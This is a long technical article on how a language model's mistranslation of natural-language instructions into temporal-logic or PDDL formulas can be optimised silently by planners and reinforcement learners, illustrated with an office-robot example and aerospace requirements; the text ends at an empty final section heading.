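# Silent misspecification: when a mistranslated formula becomes an agent's objective

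## Instructions, formulas and the agents that act on them

Silent misspecification is a failure in systems that use a formal specification to carry out instructions given in ordinary language. A language model translates the instruction into a formula, and a planner or a reinforcement learner (a program that learns how to behave from reward) works out how to make the formula true. If the formula is grammatically valid but means something other than the instruction, the agent can satisfy it exactly, with no error message, and still do something the user did not want.

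Suppose a user tells a robot in an office building, "Go to the lab and always keep off the wet floor." A language model could drive the robot directly from that sentence, but the available guarantees apply to formulas. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) explains that, given a model of the robot and a task in a formal language, known algorithms compute a controller that carries out the task by construction. No algorithm can do this for an English sentence. Similarly, in automated planning, traditional planners ensure that their solutions are correct, as *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) points out, while a language model that writes the plan itself gives no such assurance. Few users can write the formulas, so a translator lets them have the guarantee without learning the formal language.

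Reinforcement learning gives a further reason: numerical rewards can express a task badly. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, consider an agent that should reach a goal without touching a bad state. One route always passes through a bad state for a single step. The other avoids bad states, except that with probability p the agent slips into one and stays there forever. If the aim is zero contact with bad states, the second route is better whenever p is below 1. Suppose the agent instead receives a reward of 1 at the goal and a penalty r for each step in a bad state, with future rewards and penalties multiplied by 0.8 for each step of delay. The total penalty for a permanent stay is then r/(1 − 0.8) = 5r, compared with r for a single step. At p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 leads the agent to choose the second route, but once p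 reaches 0.2, no positive penalty does. The requirement "no bad state until the goal", which can be written as a one-line formula, favours the second route at every p below 1.

### Traces and temporal operators

Most of the formulas in this field are written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs. LTL starts from atomic propositions, statements that are true or false at a given moment. The robot needs two: *lab*, true when it is in the lab, and *wet*, true when it is on wet floor. A labelling function maps each state of the robot to the set of propositions that are true in it. As the robot moves, it produces a trace, the sequence of these sets, one for each step. Traces in LTL are infinite, so if the robot parks for good, its trace repeats the same set for ever.

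Four operators make statements about time:

- X φ ("next"): φ holds at the following step.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always", from "globally"): φ holds now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.

Many papers print ○, ◇ and □ for X, F and G. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) defines φ U ψ, "φ until ψ", as holding at step i if ψ holds at some step k ≥ i and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including k. From step k onwards, φ may or may not hold. F and G can be defined using U, with F φ as "true U φ" and G φ as ¬F ¬φ, "it never happens that φ fails".

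Operators nest, and the formulas get hard to read fairly quickly. One instruction that Schön and colleagues use as an example puts parking lot 2 off limits each time the robot is at street 5, and lifts the ban once it gets to house 4. As a formula this is G (street_5 → (¬parking_lot_2 U house_4)). The robot's own instruction is simpler. Its correct formula is

**F lab ∧ G ¬wet**

that is, the robot is in the lab at some step, and at no step is it on wet floor. Here are two walks to check against it:

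| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk A | – | – | lab | – | – |
| Walk B | – | – | lab | wet | – |

Walk A satisfies the formula because *lab* holds at step 2, as F lab requires, and *wet* holds at no step, as G ¬wet requires. (X lab, by contrast, is false at step 0 and true at step 1.) Walk B also satisfies F lab, but the robot crosses the wet floor at step 3 on its way home, so G ¬wet is false and so is the whole formula. Like the user's "always", G covers the way back as well as the way there.

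While the robot is still moving, one wet step is enough to refute G ¬wet, but no number of dry steps can confirm it, since the next step might be wet. F lab can be confirmed by a single visit to the lab but not refuted, because the robot might still arrive later.

A formula thus divides all possible traces into those that satisfy it and those that do not, and this division is its meaning. Two formulas are semantically equivalent if exactly the same traces satisfy both, even if they are written very differently. For example, ¬F wet ∧ (true U lab) looks little like the robot's formula but is equivalent to it. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a translation as correct when it is equivalent to the reference formula, however it is written, and uses Spot, a software library for temporal logic, to compare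 the two. A single trace that satisfies only one of two formulas is enough to show that they are not equivalent.

### From the sentence to the agent

An instruction first goes to the translator, which has two jobs. It must get the logic right, by choosing the correct operators and arranging them correctly, and it must connect the symbols to the world, which English and colleagues call grounding. In their warehouse examples, "drop off the long chair to the loading dock" has to become deliver(bench, loading_dock), because *bench* is the name the warehouse system uses. For the office robot, *wet* has to be tied to the right sensor reading or the right patch of the map, and it can be tied to the wrong corridor even when the formula's logic is correct.

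Systems differ in whether they consult the user before acting on the formula. Bayat and colleagues turn the formula back into English by fixed rules and ask the user to confirm it before their software builds a controller. Schön and colleagues require their translator to run on board the robot, without a network connection and without asking the user for clarification. In both cases, the formula then goes to one of two kinds of machinery.

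The first kind is a planner or, in control engineering, a synthesis algorithm. It takes the formula and a model of what the robot can do, and derives behaviour that satisfies the formula. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), which covers a robot system of this type, describes the result as correct only relative to the translated specification, its grounding and the modelled actions. Correctness in this sense does not guarantee that these express the user's task or that the physical robot will execute the plan.

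The second kind is a reinforcement learner, which starts without a model of its environment and learns its behaviour by trial and error. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that trains such an agent. A foundation model (a large general-purpose model, GPT-4o in most of the experiments) receives a task description and a picture of the environment. It writes the task as a small state machine, along with a labelling function, the Python code that decides when each event has occurred. A second model criticises the draft over several rounds, a human may approve or correct it, and the agent then trains on the reward from the state machine. The structure of the task and the meaning of its symbols therefore both come from the same foundation model.

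### Automata, reward machines and planning goals

Planners usually first convert the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that processes a trace one step at a time and keeps track of progress. For F lab ∧ G ¬wet, three states are enough: *en route*, *visited* and *broken*. The automaton starts in *en route*. Any step with *wet* moves it to *broken*, and it never leaves. A dry step with *lab* moves it from *en route* to *visited*, where it remains as long as the floor stays dry. Because traces are infinite, there is no last state to inspect, so planners use a Büchi automaton, which accepts a trace if the run passes through an accepting state infinitely often. The accepting state here is *visited*. Walk A reaches it and stays there, so it passes. Walk B reaches it at step 2 but moves to *broken* at step 3, so it fails. A robot that circles a dry corridor forever stays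 in *en route* and also fails. Every LTL formula has a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it, as Bayat and colleagues note. The conversion therefore preserves the meaning of the formula, including any mistake in it. The planner then tracks the robot's position and the automaton's state together.

A reward machine is the reinforcement learner's counterpart. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a finite set of states with a rule for moving between them, based on which propositions currently hold, and a rule for what reward to give in each. In their example, an agent must deliver coffee to an office without stepping on the decorations. The machine stays in its first state until the agent picks up coffee, then moves to a second. If the agent then reaches the office, the machine gives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. If the agent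 steps on a decoration at any point, the episode ends with no reward. The states give the agent a memory, which it needs because the right action depends on whether it already has the coffee, and it cannot tell that from its position alone. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) explains that the reward becomes Markovian over pairs of environment state and machine state, meaning that it no longer depends on anything earlier, so standard learning algorithms apply.

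The coffee machine stops at delivery, so it can't be copied directly for the wet-floor task. A copy that gave its reward and stopped at the lab would hold the robot to dry floor only on the way there, whereas a machine for "always" has to keep running after arrival. Toro Icarte and colleagues' definition permits machines with no final state, but learning "always" from experience raises a more basic problem. Littman and colleagues describe an agent with two actions, each of which may or may not keep it in a good state forever. To choose the better one, the agent may have to know whether the chance of staying there at each step is exactly 1 or slightly less, and no finite number of trials can settle that. Their remedy is a variant of LTL in which each operator expires at a random time, which in effect gives the obligation a horizon.

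In the planning language PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language) the task looks different again. A PDDL problem comes in two files. The domain file lists the available actions, each with preconditions that must hold before it and effects that hold after it. The problem file gives the objects, the initial state and the goal. In the classical form of the language, the goal is a set of facts that must be true when the plan ends. "Go to the lab" fits easily:

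```
(:goal (robot-at lab))
```

The second half of the instruction does not fit, because it concerns every state along the way and the goal clause only the last. PDDL 3.0, which the International Planning Competition introduced for its fifth contest, added constraints on the whole course of a plan, and with these one can write:

```
(:constraints (always (not (on-wet-floor))))
```

Planning.wiki, a community reference, illustrates *always* with a package that must stay in its lorry throughout. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (2025) defines *always* as requiring a condition to hold in every state of the plan, from the first to the last. That sequence is finite, so the constraint stops applying when the plan ends, and it covers the trip home from the lab only if the plan includes that trip.

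Much of the work on translating English into PDDL uses only the classical form of the language. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) had models translate the informal test goals of video-game testers. Of their 90 test goals, 45 cannot be expressed in the language or the given domain, and they instructed the models to answer "Goal cannot be expressed" for these. Otherwise, a model could produce a goal clause that parses but leaves out part of the goal.

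### Three questions about a formula

Three questions apply to each of these specifications: is it well-formed, can the agent achieve it, and does it mean what the user said? Zuo and colleagues use similar categories for generated PDDL (parseable, solvable and correct), and *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) uses nearly the same scheme.

A parser can check whether a formula is well-formed. "F lab ∧ G" is not, since G has nothing to apply to, and any tool will reject it. Some translators cannot make such errors. Schön and colleagues' system writes no free text; in one version, it picks answers to fixed questions, such as whether there is a place the robot must never enter, and a fixed rule assembles the formula from the answers. Every output is therefore well-formed, though Schön and colleagues note that this does not make it accurate.

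Achievability depends on the world as well as on the formula. No trace satisfies F lab ∧ G ¬lab. F lab ∧ G ¬wet is satisfiable, but not in a building where the only corridor to the lab is wet. There, the planner will report failure even though the translation is correct. Bayat and colleagues tested the requirements that their translator had got right and their synthesis software could handle. For 97.27% of these, they found a controller that guaranteed success from at least one starting state. The system could not act on the remaining few, although their translations were faithful. A wrong formula may also be achievable, and it will often be easier to achieve than the correct one.

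Answering the third question requires something to compare the formula with. Ideally this would be the user's intent, meaning the set of behaviours the user would accept as carrying out the instruction. Benchmarks instead use a reference formula prepared in advance. For PDDL, Zuo and colleagues turn both problem files into graphs of objects and facts and test whether the graphs match. Before testing the harder cases, they add to each goal whatever must be true in every goal state the agent can reach, so that a fact stated in one file but implicit in the other does not count as a difference. In daily use there is no reference formula, because a user who had one would not need the translator. Earlier evaluations often checked only whether a planner could solve the generated problem. Zuo and colleagues object that a model can pass that test with valid PDDL that has nothing to do with the user's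 instructions.

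## What a silent error is and the forms it takes

Suppose the translator gets one letter of the robot's formula wrong and produces F lab ∧ F ¬wet. The parser accepts it, the planner finds a route, the robot drives to the lab and the system reports success. No error message appears, yet the route may cross the wet floor.

Let I be the set of traces that match the user's intent, and let L(φ) be the set of traces that satisfy a formula φ. The formula is a mistranslation if L(φ) ≠ I. It is a *silent error* if it also passes every check that the system applies before and while acting on it. Users never write I down, and they may not have decided every case, such as whether a robot that takes three weeks to reach the lab is still carrying out the instruction. For the office robot, assume that I is exactly the set of traces that satisfy F lab ∧ G ¬wet.

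### Silence depends on the checks

Whether a mistranslation is silent depends on the system's checks as well as on the formula. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses "silent failures" for formulas that are syntactically valid but semantically incorrect, which fits a system whose only check is a parser. After a formula parses, the translator in *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) also tests whether at least one trace satisfies it and at least one trace violates it. A formula that no trace satisfies is a contradiction, and one that every trace satisfies is a tautology, so neither is a plausible translation of a request for particular behaviour.

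Quansah and Bonnah then sorted the outputs whose meaning differed from the reference formula. Of these, 8.7% did not parse, 12.3% were contradictions and 7.4% were tautologies. The remaining 71.6% passed all three checks. With a parser alone, 91.3% would have passed. Quansah and Bonnah claim only that the checks can show that a translation is "not obviously wrong".

Their system also tries to repair rejected formulas with small edits, such as adding a missing parenthesis, and reruns the checks. Of the repaired formulas, 18.4% were equivalent to the reference, compared with 29.1% of those that needed no repair. So roughly four out of five repairs turned a detected error into an undetected one.

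A permissive grammar can hide errors too. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed students who wrote LTL in Electrum, a language that uses English words for operators, such as *after* for X. Some students put *after* between two clauses, as one would in English. At the time, Electrum read a space between two terms as "and", so their formulas parsed, although one of them required a light to be on and off at once. Greenman and colleagues reported this to the board of Alloy, the modelling tool that Electrum extends, and the board agreed to read only line breaks as "and". The same formula now produces a syntax error.

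A person who reads the formula before the system acts on it is another check, but can also miss errors. Greenman and colleagues began their study after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and the audience did not correct it, despite knowing some LTL.

### Failures that resemble a silent error

A parser rejects a formula with a syntax error, so the user learns that something went wrong. Syntax errors also seem to be a small part of the problem. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) lists the faults in a set of failed translations, where one formula can have several. The list includes 2 cases of wrong syntax, 32 of missing phrases, and 23 of logic that may come out true even when the system violates the requirement.

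An ambiguous instruction is harder to separate from a silent error, because it often causes one. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, discuss the command "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". The ban on A may apply only to the trip to C, or to the whole task. Leaving out the time limits, the two readings are

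- F B ∨ (F C ∧ G ¬A)
- F (B ∨ C) ∧ G ¬A

A planner working from the upper formula may pass through A on its way to B. Both formulas are fair translations of the sentence, but if the user meant A to be off limits throughout, the upper one is a mistranslation by the definition above, since it accepts traces the user would reject. Reading the sentence more closely would not have prevented this error, because the translator could only guess what the user meant or ask.

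Vague wording causes similar problems. One requirement in Ma and colleagues' collection requires a control system to start adjusting its heading "as soon as possible" after a command. Their translator used F, which allows any finite delay, while the engineers expected X, which means the next step. Ma and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the requirement, which doesn't specify the timing. *LTLGuard* (2026) likewise lists ambiguous requirements separately when the generated formula differs from the expected one.

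With a grounding error, the formula can be right while the facts the system records do not match the building. If *wet* is tied to the wrong corridor, for example, the robot again walks through the puddle without signaling a problem. Finding the error requires comparing the map with the building, because comparing the formula with the instruction will not reveal it.

The formula itself can also be wrong because it contains the wrong symbol. The general-purpose models that Quansah and Bonnah tested often used proposition names that were not on the list supplied with the requirement. A simple lookup catches those names but misses a listed name that stands for something else.

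With a silent error, the agent's reward may be high because the agent has learned to satisfy the wrong formula. When an agent has the right objective but fails to learn how to achieve it, its reward stays low, which anyone watching the training can see.

Finally, a faulty hand-written reward can lead to the same behaviour as a silent error. In Littman and colleagues' example, a designer who picks the wrong penalty gets an agent that prefers the wrong route. The designer's numbers are the only statement of the task in that case, whereas a mistranslated formula can be compared with the user's original sentence, which states the task correctly.

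### Wrong versions of the robot's formula

Quansah and Bonnah's equivalence test can classify mistranslations by which traces they wrongly accept or reject. Given a generated formula φ and a reference ψ, it looks for a trace that satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ and for one that satisfies ¬φ ∧ ψ. If it finds neither, the formulas are equivalent. If traces exist only for φ ∧ ¬ψ, φ is too weak, because it accepts everything the user intended and more. If they exist only for ¬φ ∧ ψ, φ is too strong, because it accepts only part of what the user intended. If they exist for both, the formulas are incomparable. A contradiction is the extreme case of too strong and a tautology the extreme case of too weak, but they behave differently enough to deserve a separate label, degenerate.

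Walks A and B from the previous section are not enough to tell all the wrong versions apart. Here are four more:

- Walk C crosses a dry rug at step 1, visits the lab at step 2 and leaves.
- Walk D reaches the lab at step 2 and parks there for good, dry throughout.
- Walk E crosses wet floor at step 1, visits the lab at step 2 and stays dry afterwards.
- In "Still", the robot stands on dry floor outside the lab forever.

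Only walk C touches the rug. The table shows which walks satisfy each formula.

| Formula | Compared with the intent | A | B | C | D | E | Still |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F lab ∧ G ¬wet | equivalent | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| F lab ∧ F ¬wet | too weak | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| ¬wet U lab | too weak | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| F (lab ∧ G ¬wet) | too weak | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
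| F G lab ∧ G ¬wet | too strong | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| F lab ∧ G ¬rug | incomparable | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| F lab ∧ F wet | incomparable | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| F lab ∧ G ¬lab | always false | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| F lab ∨ G ¬lab | always true | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The formula F lab ∧ F ¬wet is **too weak**. It accepts every intended trace, because a floor that is dry at every step is dry at some step. But the robot starts on dry floor, so F ¬wet is already true at step 0 and doesn't constrain any later step. The robot then takes whatever route to the lab the planner ranked best. If that route happens to be dry, nobody notices the error until the planner picks a wet one.

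The formula ¬wet U lab keeps the robot dry on the way to the lab but leaves the way back unprotected, so it accepts walk B. The formula F (lab ∧ G ¬wet) has the opposite gap. It uses the same symbols as the correct formula, but its parentheses make the ban on getting wet apply only from the visit onward, so the robot may wade to the lab. In both cases the user sees that the errand is done and may see wet tracks in one direction. Misplaced operators of this kind seem to be common. Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 wrong formulas that had passed their checks, and 41% had the wrong logical scope.

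Whether ¬wet U lab does any harm depends on when the trace ends. Some systems use a version of LTL for finite traces, often written LTLf. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues) compares the two versions. On a finite trace, G covers only the steps up to and including the last one. If the episode ends as soon as the robot reaches the lab, there is no return trip on which it must avoid wet floor. The formulas then differ only at the arrival step, where G ¬wet requires dry floor and ¬wet U lab does not. If the lab's own floor is dry, the two formulas accept the same traces, so ¬wet U lab is a correct translation.

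**Too strong.** F G lab means that from some step on the robot is in the lab at every step. F G lab ∧ G ¬wet therefore accepts walk D and rejects walk A, although the user, who only said "go to the lab", would accept either. The user sees a robot that arrives by a dry route and never leaves. This may be fine, since the user would accept any trace that satisfies a too-strong formula. The problem appears when the robot cannot meet the extra demand. If it also has to visit a charger outside the lab every few hours, the planner will wrongly report that the task is impossible. The user will see this failure, but the report gives no reason to suspect the translation.

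Here too, the meaning changes on a finite trace, where F G lab means only that the robot is in the lab at the last step. In the finite-trace study, six student answers used F G green to express "Green is on in the final state" in ordinary LTL. That formula would be correct on a finite trace, but ordinary LTL uses infinite traces, which have no final state, so it means that the light eventually stays on for good.

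Scope errors can also make a formula too strong. In an example from Quansah and Bonnah, the translator produces (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r). Every trace that satisfies the generated formula also satisfies the intended one. Either r holds at step 0, or p U q fails, in which case q is false at step 0. Both cases make q → r true at step 0, which is enough to satisfy the intended formula. But a trace where p holds at step 0, q only at step 1 and r never satisfies the intended formula, because q is false at step 0, and violates the generated one.

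A mistranslated formula is **incomparable** with the intended one when it accepts some walks it should reject and rejects some it should accept. For example, F lab ∧ G ¬rug bans the rug instead of the puddle, so it accepts walk B, which goes through the puddle, and rejects walk C, which is fine. The user sees the robot detour around a harmless rug, possibly through the puddle.

Dropping a negation can turn a ban into a requirement. If the translator writes the ban as ¬F wet but loses the ¬, the robot's formula becomes F lab ∧ F wet, and the user would reject every trace that satisfies it. A planner given this formula will send the robot out of its way to find a wet floor. Gordon warns in *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic* that a wrong formula may constrain a system too little or may make misbehaviour a requirement.

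**Degenerate.** F lab ∧ G ¬lab is a contradiction, so a planner will find no plan and report that. A reinforcement learner without a satisfiability check may train without ever earning the reward for completing the task, which looks to the user like a failure to learn. F lab ∨ G ¬lab, "the robot gets to the lab or it never does", is always true. The shortest plan is to do nothing, so the user sees a stationary robot and a report of success. The checks that Quansah and Bonnah use easily catch both formulas, so neither error would be silent in a system that has those checks.

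### Two aerospace requirements

The robot's errors are invented, but Ma and colleagues examine two requirements from real aerospace systems that GPT-4o mistranslated when they asked it directly for an LTL formula. They report consistent results with nl2spec, a tool that guides the model with templates.

One requirement concerns inertial navigation, which computes a vehicle's position from its own motion sensors. When this mode is valid, the output "will be set to" one of four navigation computations. Write *valid* for the mode and *set* for the condition that the output is one of the four. In this shorthand, the two formulas are

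- GPT-4o: G (valid → set)
- Reference: G (valid → F set)

The paper's reference formula puts an F ("eventually") before each of the four options, which is equivalent to putting a single F before all four joined by "or". GPT-4o left out the F, so its formula requires the output to be set in the same step that the mode is valid. Ma and colleagues point out that the system may need some time to choose the computation.

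F *set* means that *set* holds now or later, so *set* entails F *set*, and every trace that satisfies GPT-4o's formula also satisfies the reference. But a trace where the mode is valid only at step 0 and the output is first set at step 1 satisfies the reference and violates GPT-4o's formula, so GPT-4o's formula is too strong. An engineer who checked a correct navigation system against it could see a violation and might look for the fault in the system.

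But the reference formula is rather loose. It allows the output to be set a million steps later, or after the mode has ended. LTL cannot directly state a deadline in seconds, so Ma and colleagues left requirements with explicit deadlines out of their collection. The engineers may have wanted something between the two formulas.

The other requirement concerns a system that computes angles with two navigation modules. While it does so, the input attitude angle shall be a weighted average of the two modules' angles, with weights 0.6 and 0.4, unless the system switches to a single module or the GPS signal is restored. Write *dual* for the use of two modules, *avg* for the correct average, and *exit* for either of the two events after "unless". Then the formulas are

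- GPT-4o: G ((dual ∧ ¬exit) → avg)
- Reference: G (dual → (avg U exit))

GPT-4o turned "unless" into an extra precondition, which made its formula too weak. The reference entails that formula. If a trace satisfies the reference, and *dual* holds at some step i while *exit* does not, then *exit* must hold at some later step k, and *avg* must hold at every step from i up to but not including k. So *avg* holds at i, which is all GPT-4o's formula requires.

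The following trace shows that the entailment does not run the other way:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | dual, avg | – | exit |

At step 1 the system is no longer in dual mode, but neither exit event has happened. The precondition of GPT-4o's formula is false at this step, so the formula allows any attitude angle. Under the reference formula, the requirement that began at step 0 lasts until an exit event, so the missing average at step 1 violates it.

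The reference also differs from GPT-4o's formula in a way that is harder to defend. Suppose the system stays in dual mode forever, computes the average correctly at every step, and never gets its GPS signal back. GPT-4o's formula accepts this, but the reference rejects it because U requires *exit* to happen eventually. "Unless the GPS signal is restored" does not normally imply that the signal will be restored, so many people would translate the sentence with W, the "weak until", which is like U but does not require the second event to happen.

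GPT-4o's formula is still too weak compared with the W version, because it accepts the trace in the table and the W version does not. But if the system can leave dual mode only through one of the exits, the two formulas accept the same traces and GPT-4o's translation is correct. So whether the translation is correct depends on a single letter in the reference and on an assumption about the system that the requirement does not state.

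The two examples also show that the look of a mistake is a poor guide to whether it strengthens or weakens a formula. Leaving out an "eventually" on the right of an arrow strengthens the formula, while adding a condition on the left weakens it. All of the formulas here parse, and none is a contradiction or a tautology, so GPT-4o's versions would also have passed Quansah and Bonnah's checks.

### The same mistakes in people

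People make these errors too. Greenman and colleagues ran four rounds of surveys, three with students on a logic course and one with 29 researchers who had experience of LTL. In the last three rounds, participants translated short English sentences about a panel of lights or a toy locomotive into formulas. Of those rounds, 47% of the answers were wrong in the two with students and 28% in the one with researchers. When participants translated formulas into English, the error rates were 23% and 24% for the students and 15% for the researchers.

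The most common mistake in writing formulas concerned "always", which people usually left out. One of the sentences described a red light that, every time it is on, goes off at the next step and comes back on at the step after. For this, one participant wrote

red → (X ¬red ∧ X X red)

without the G that should surround it. The formula then applies only to the first step, and if the light is off at that step, it requires nothing at all. The equivalent for the robot is F lab ∧ ¬wet, which is satisfied by any trip to the lab that starts on dry floor.

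People misunderstood "until" mostly when reading formulas. Half the students in one round and nine of eleven in another treated U as if it were W, as did two of the researchers. A person who makes this mistake may think that ¬wet U lab lets the robot stay where it is, and may therefore add an unnecessary but harmless F lab. The reverse mistake, treating W as U, is harmful because a robot that stands on dry floor for ever satisfies ¬wet W lab.

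Some participants also believed that x U y requires x to become false when y becomes true. On that reading, ¬wet U lab would require the robot to get wet when it reaches the lab. The survey's commentary also contains an error about U. It describes (G red) U ¬red, a common wrong answer, as unsatisfiable, but any trace that starts with the light off satisfies it, because an "until" can be fulfilled immediately.

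Experts made a third mistake about as easily as students did. To express that the red light is on in exactly one state, people wrote F (red ∧ X G ¬red), which means that at some step the light is on and from the next step it stays off. This is too weak, because it allows the light to go on and off any number of times before that step. Four of the researchers in the 2022 survey made this kind of mistake, apparently expecting F to pick out the first time the light comes on.

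In the later finite-trace study, 14 people made this error, including some respondents from a symposium on temporal logic for AI. About a third of the formulas the symposium group wrote were wrong, although some of the group had a 15-minute limit. Two people in that study also wrote G (blue ∧ X ¬blue) for a light that alternates. This is a contradiction because it requires the light to be on at every step and off at the next.

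Participants in these surveys had no solver to test their formulas with, but Greenman and colleagues doubt that practical tools would automatically catch such errors. If a designer builds the same misunderstanding into both the system and the formula, the two agree and the tool finds no counterexample.

Gordon reanalysed the 2022 data and linked 12 of the 15 expert mistakes and 12 of the 25 student mistakes to features of English rather than to logic. A sentence such as "The door will open when you approach" can describe one occasion or a standing rule, and English does not mark the difference. The missing "always" is a mistake of this kind, since people often leave the word out when they write a standing rule. The sentence "I got on my horse and I rode into the sunset" implies an order that the logical "and" does not have.

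Only one person coded the answers, the set was small, and Gordon acknowledges that some of the mistakes may have been random slips. He expects language models to have similar weak points because they are known to have difficulty with implied meaning and time, but he did not test any. GPT-4o's handling of "will be set" and "unless" is at least consistent with his expectation, since the reader has to infer the timing in both requirements.

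## How an optimizer turns a wrong formula into wrong behaviour

A formula that passes the system's checks goes to an optimizer, a program that looks for the behaviour most likely to make the formula true. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure for reinforcement learning in four steps. The system converts the formula into an automaton, combines the automaton with the environment, attaches rewards to the combination, and runs a standard learning algorithm on the result. Each step is meant to preserve the formula's meaning, so an error in the formula survives all four.

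### From formula to policy

The environment in these systems is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, and a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it may depend on everything that has happened so far. Together, the policy and the MDP determine Pr(φ), the probability that the resulting trace satisfies φ. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) defines the agent's task as finding the policy with the highest Pr(φ).

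Suppose the office robot can take two routes to the lab. The short one takes 6 steps and crosses the wet floor at step 3. The long one takes 10 steps and is dry throughout. The robot picks a route at the start, cannot turn back, and stays in the lab once it arrives. The lab floor is dry. The translator has produced F lab ∧ F ¬wet instead of F lab ∧ G ¬wet.

The automaton for the correct formula has the states *en route*, *visited* and *broken*. Once the robot has started on dry floor, the automaton for the wrong formula needs only *en route* and *visited*, and neither state records whether the robot has since been on wet floor.

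The system then builds the product of the MDP and the automaton. A state of the product is a pair (s, q), where s is the robot's state and q the automaton's. If the robot takes action a in state s, the probability of moving to (s′, q′) is

P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

Here L(s′) is the set of propositions true in s′, and δ gives the automaton's next state. The robot's dynamics are unchanged, and the automaton updates at each step. Under the correct formula, step 3 of the short route puts the product in (puddle, *broken*), and no later step can undo the violation. Under the wrong formula, the same step puts it in (puddle, *en route*), which has the same automaton state as any dry tile.

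Next, the system gives a reward of 1 when the product reaches an accepting state, here *visited*, and the learner looks for the policy that yields the most reward.

The automaton accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula, so the first step changes nothing. For the product, *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) states that, under every policy, the automaton accepts the robot's run with the same probability as the product accepts the matching run. The requirement on the reward is a little looser. Alur and colleagues call a translation into rewards optimality-preserving if every policy that is optimal for the reward is also optimal for the formula. The reverse need not hold, because when several policies are equally good for the formula, some may earn more reward for unrelated reasons, such as speed.

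Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening prove a result of this kind for their algorithm in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (2019). In an MDP with finitely many states, maximising the expected reward is asymptotically equivalent to maximising the probability of satisfying the LTL property given to the algorithm. The algorithm also calculates that probability during learning, as a certificate. For the office robot, the certificate would be 1, which is the correct probability of satisfying the wrong formula.

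A better optimizer could not notice the mistake, because it receives only the formula and never the user's sentence. Suppose one user wants the robot to keep off the wet floor, and the translator wrongly produces F lab ∧ F ¬wet. Another user wants the robot to reach the lab and to be on dry floor at least once, perhaps to calibrate a sensor, and the translator correctly produces the same formula. The two systems then have identical inputs and compute the same policy, so no improvement to the automaton, the reward or the learning algorithm can serve both users.

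### The probability of doing what the user meant

A short identity connects what the optimizer maximises with what the user wants. A trace that matches the intent either satisfies the formula or does not, so

Pr(intent) = Pr(intent and formula) + Pr(intent and not formula).

Similarly, a trace that satisfies the formula either matches the intent or does not:

Pr(formula) = Pr(intent and formula) + Pr(formula and not intent).

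Subtracting the second line from the first gives

**Pr(intent) = Pr(formula) − Pr(formula and not intent) + Pr(intent and not formula)**

This holds for every policy in every environment. The optimizer increases Pr(formula) and has no information about the other two terms. The subtracted term covers runs that the system counts as successes but the user would reject. The added term covers runs that the system counts as failures but the user would accept.

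A formula that is too weak accepts all intended traces, so the added term is zero and the error can only enlarge the subtracted term. A formula that is too strong accepts only intended traces, so the subtracted term is zero and the error can only enlarge the added term. An incomparable formula can enlarge both. If the formula is a contradiction, Pr(formula) is zero and the agent does what the user intended only by chance. If it is a tautology, Pr(formula) is 1 whatever the agent does.

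The identity also covers grounding errors, provided that the formula is evaluated on the recorded facts and the intent on the real ones. If *wet* is tied to the wrong corridor, a run through the real puddle satisfies the formula on the recorded facts and counts toward the subtracted term.

If every trace that satisfies the formula also matches the intent, the subtracted term is zero and Pr(intent) is at least Pr(formula). Any guarantee about the formula then also holds for the intent, whatever the policy and the environment. A translation is therefore safe if it implies the intent, even if the two are not equivalent. For example, F G lab ∧ G ¬wet is a mistranslation, but it is safe in this sense.

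Without containment, no such general guarantee exists, because some trace satisfies the formula but not the intent. In an environment whose only action produces that trace, every policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the intent with probability 0. If the intent is expressible in LTL, some such trace ends in a repeating cycle, so the environment needs only finitely many states. Alur and colleagues use similar single-action environments in one of their proofs. The error may still be harmless in a particular building, for example because all the floors are dry.

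Containment guarantees little if the agent can't satisfy the formula. A contradictory formula is contained in every intent, but this guarantees only that Pr(intent) is at least zero. Hasanbeig and colleagues show that when the probability of satisfying a formula is zero, their algorithm still produces a "best available" policy. That policy is best by the formula's standard, and containment doesn't prevent it from crossing the puddle.

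### Two routes to the lab

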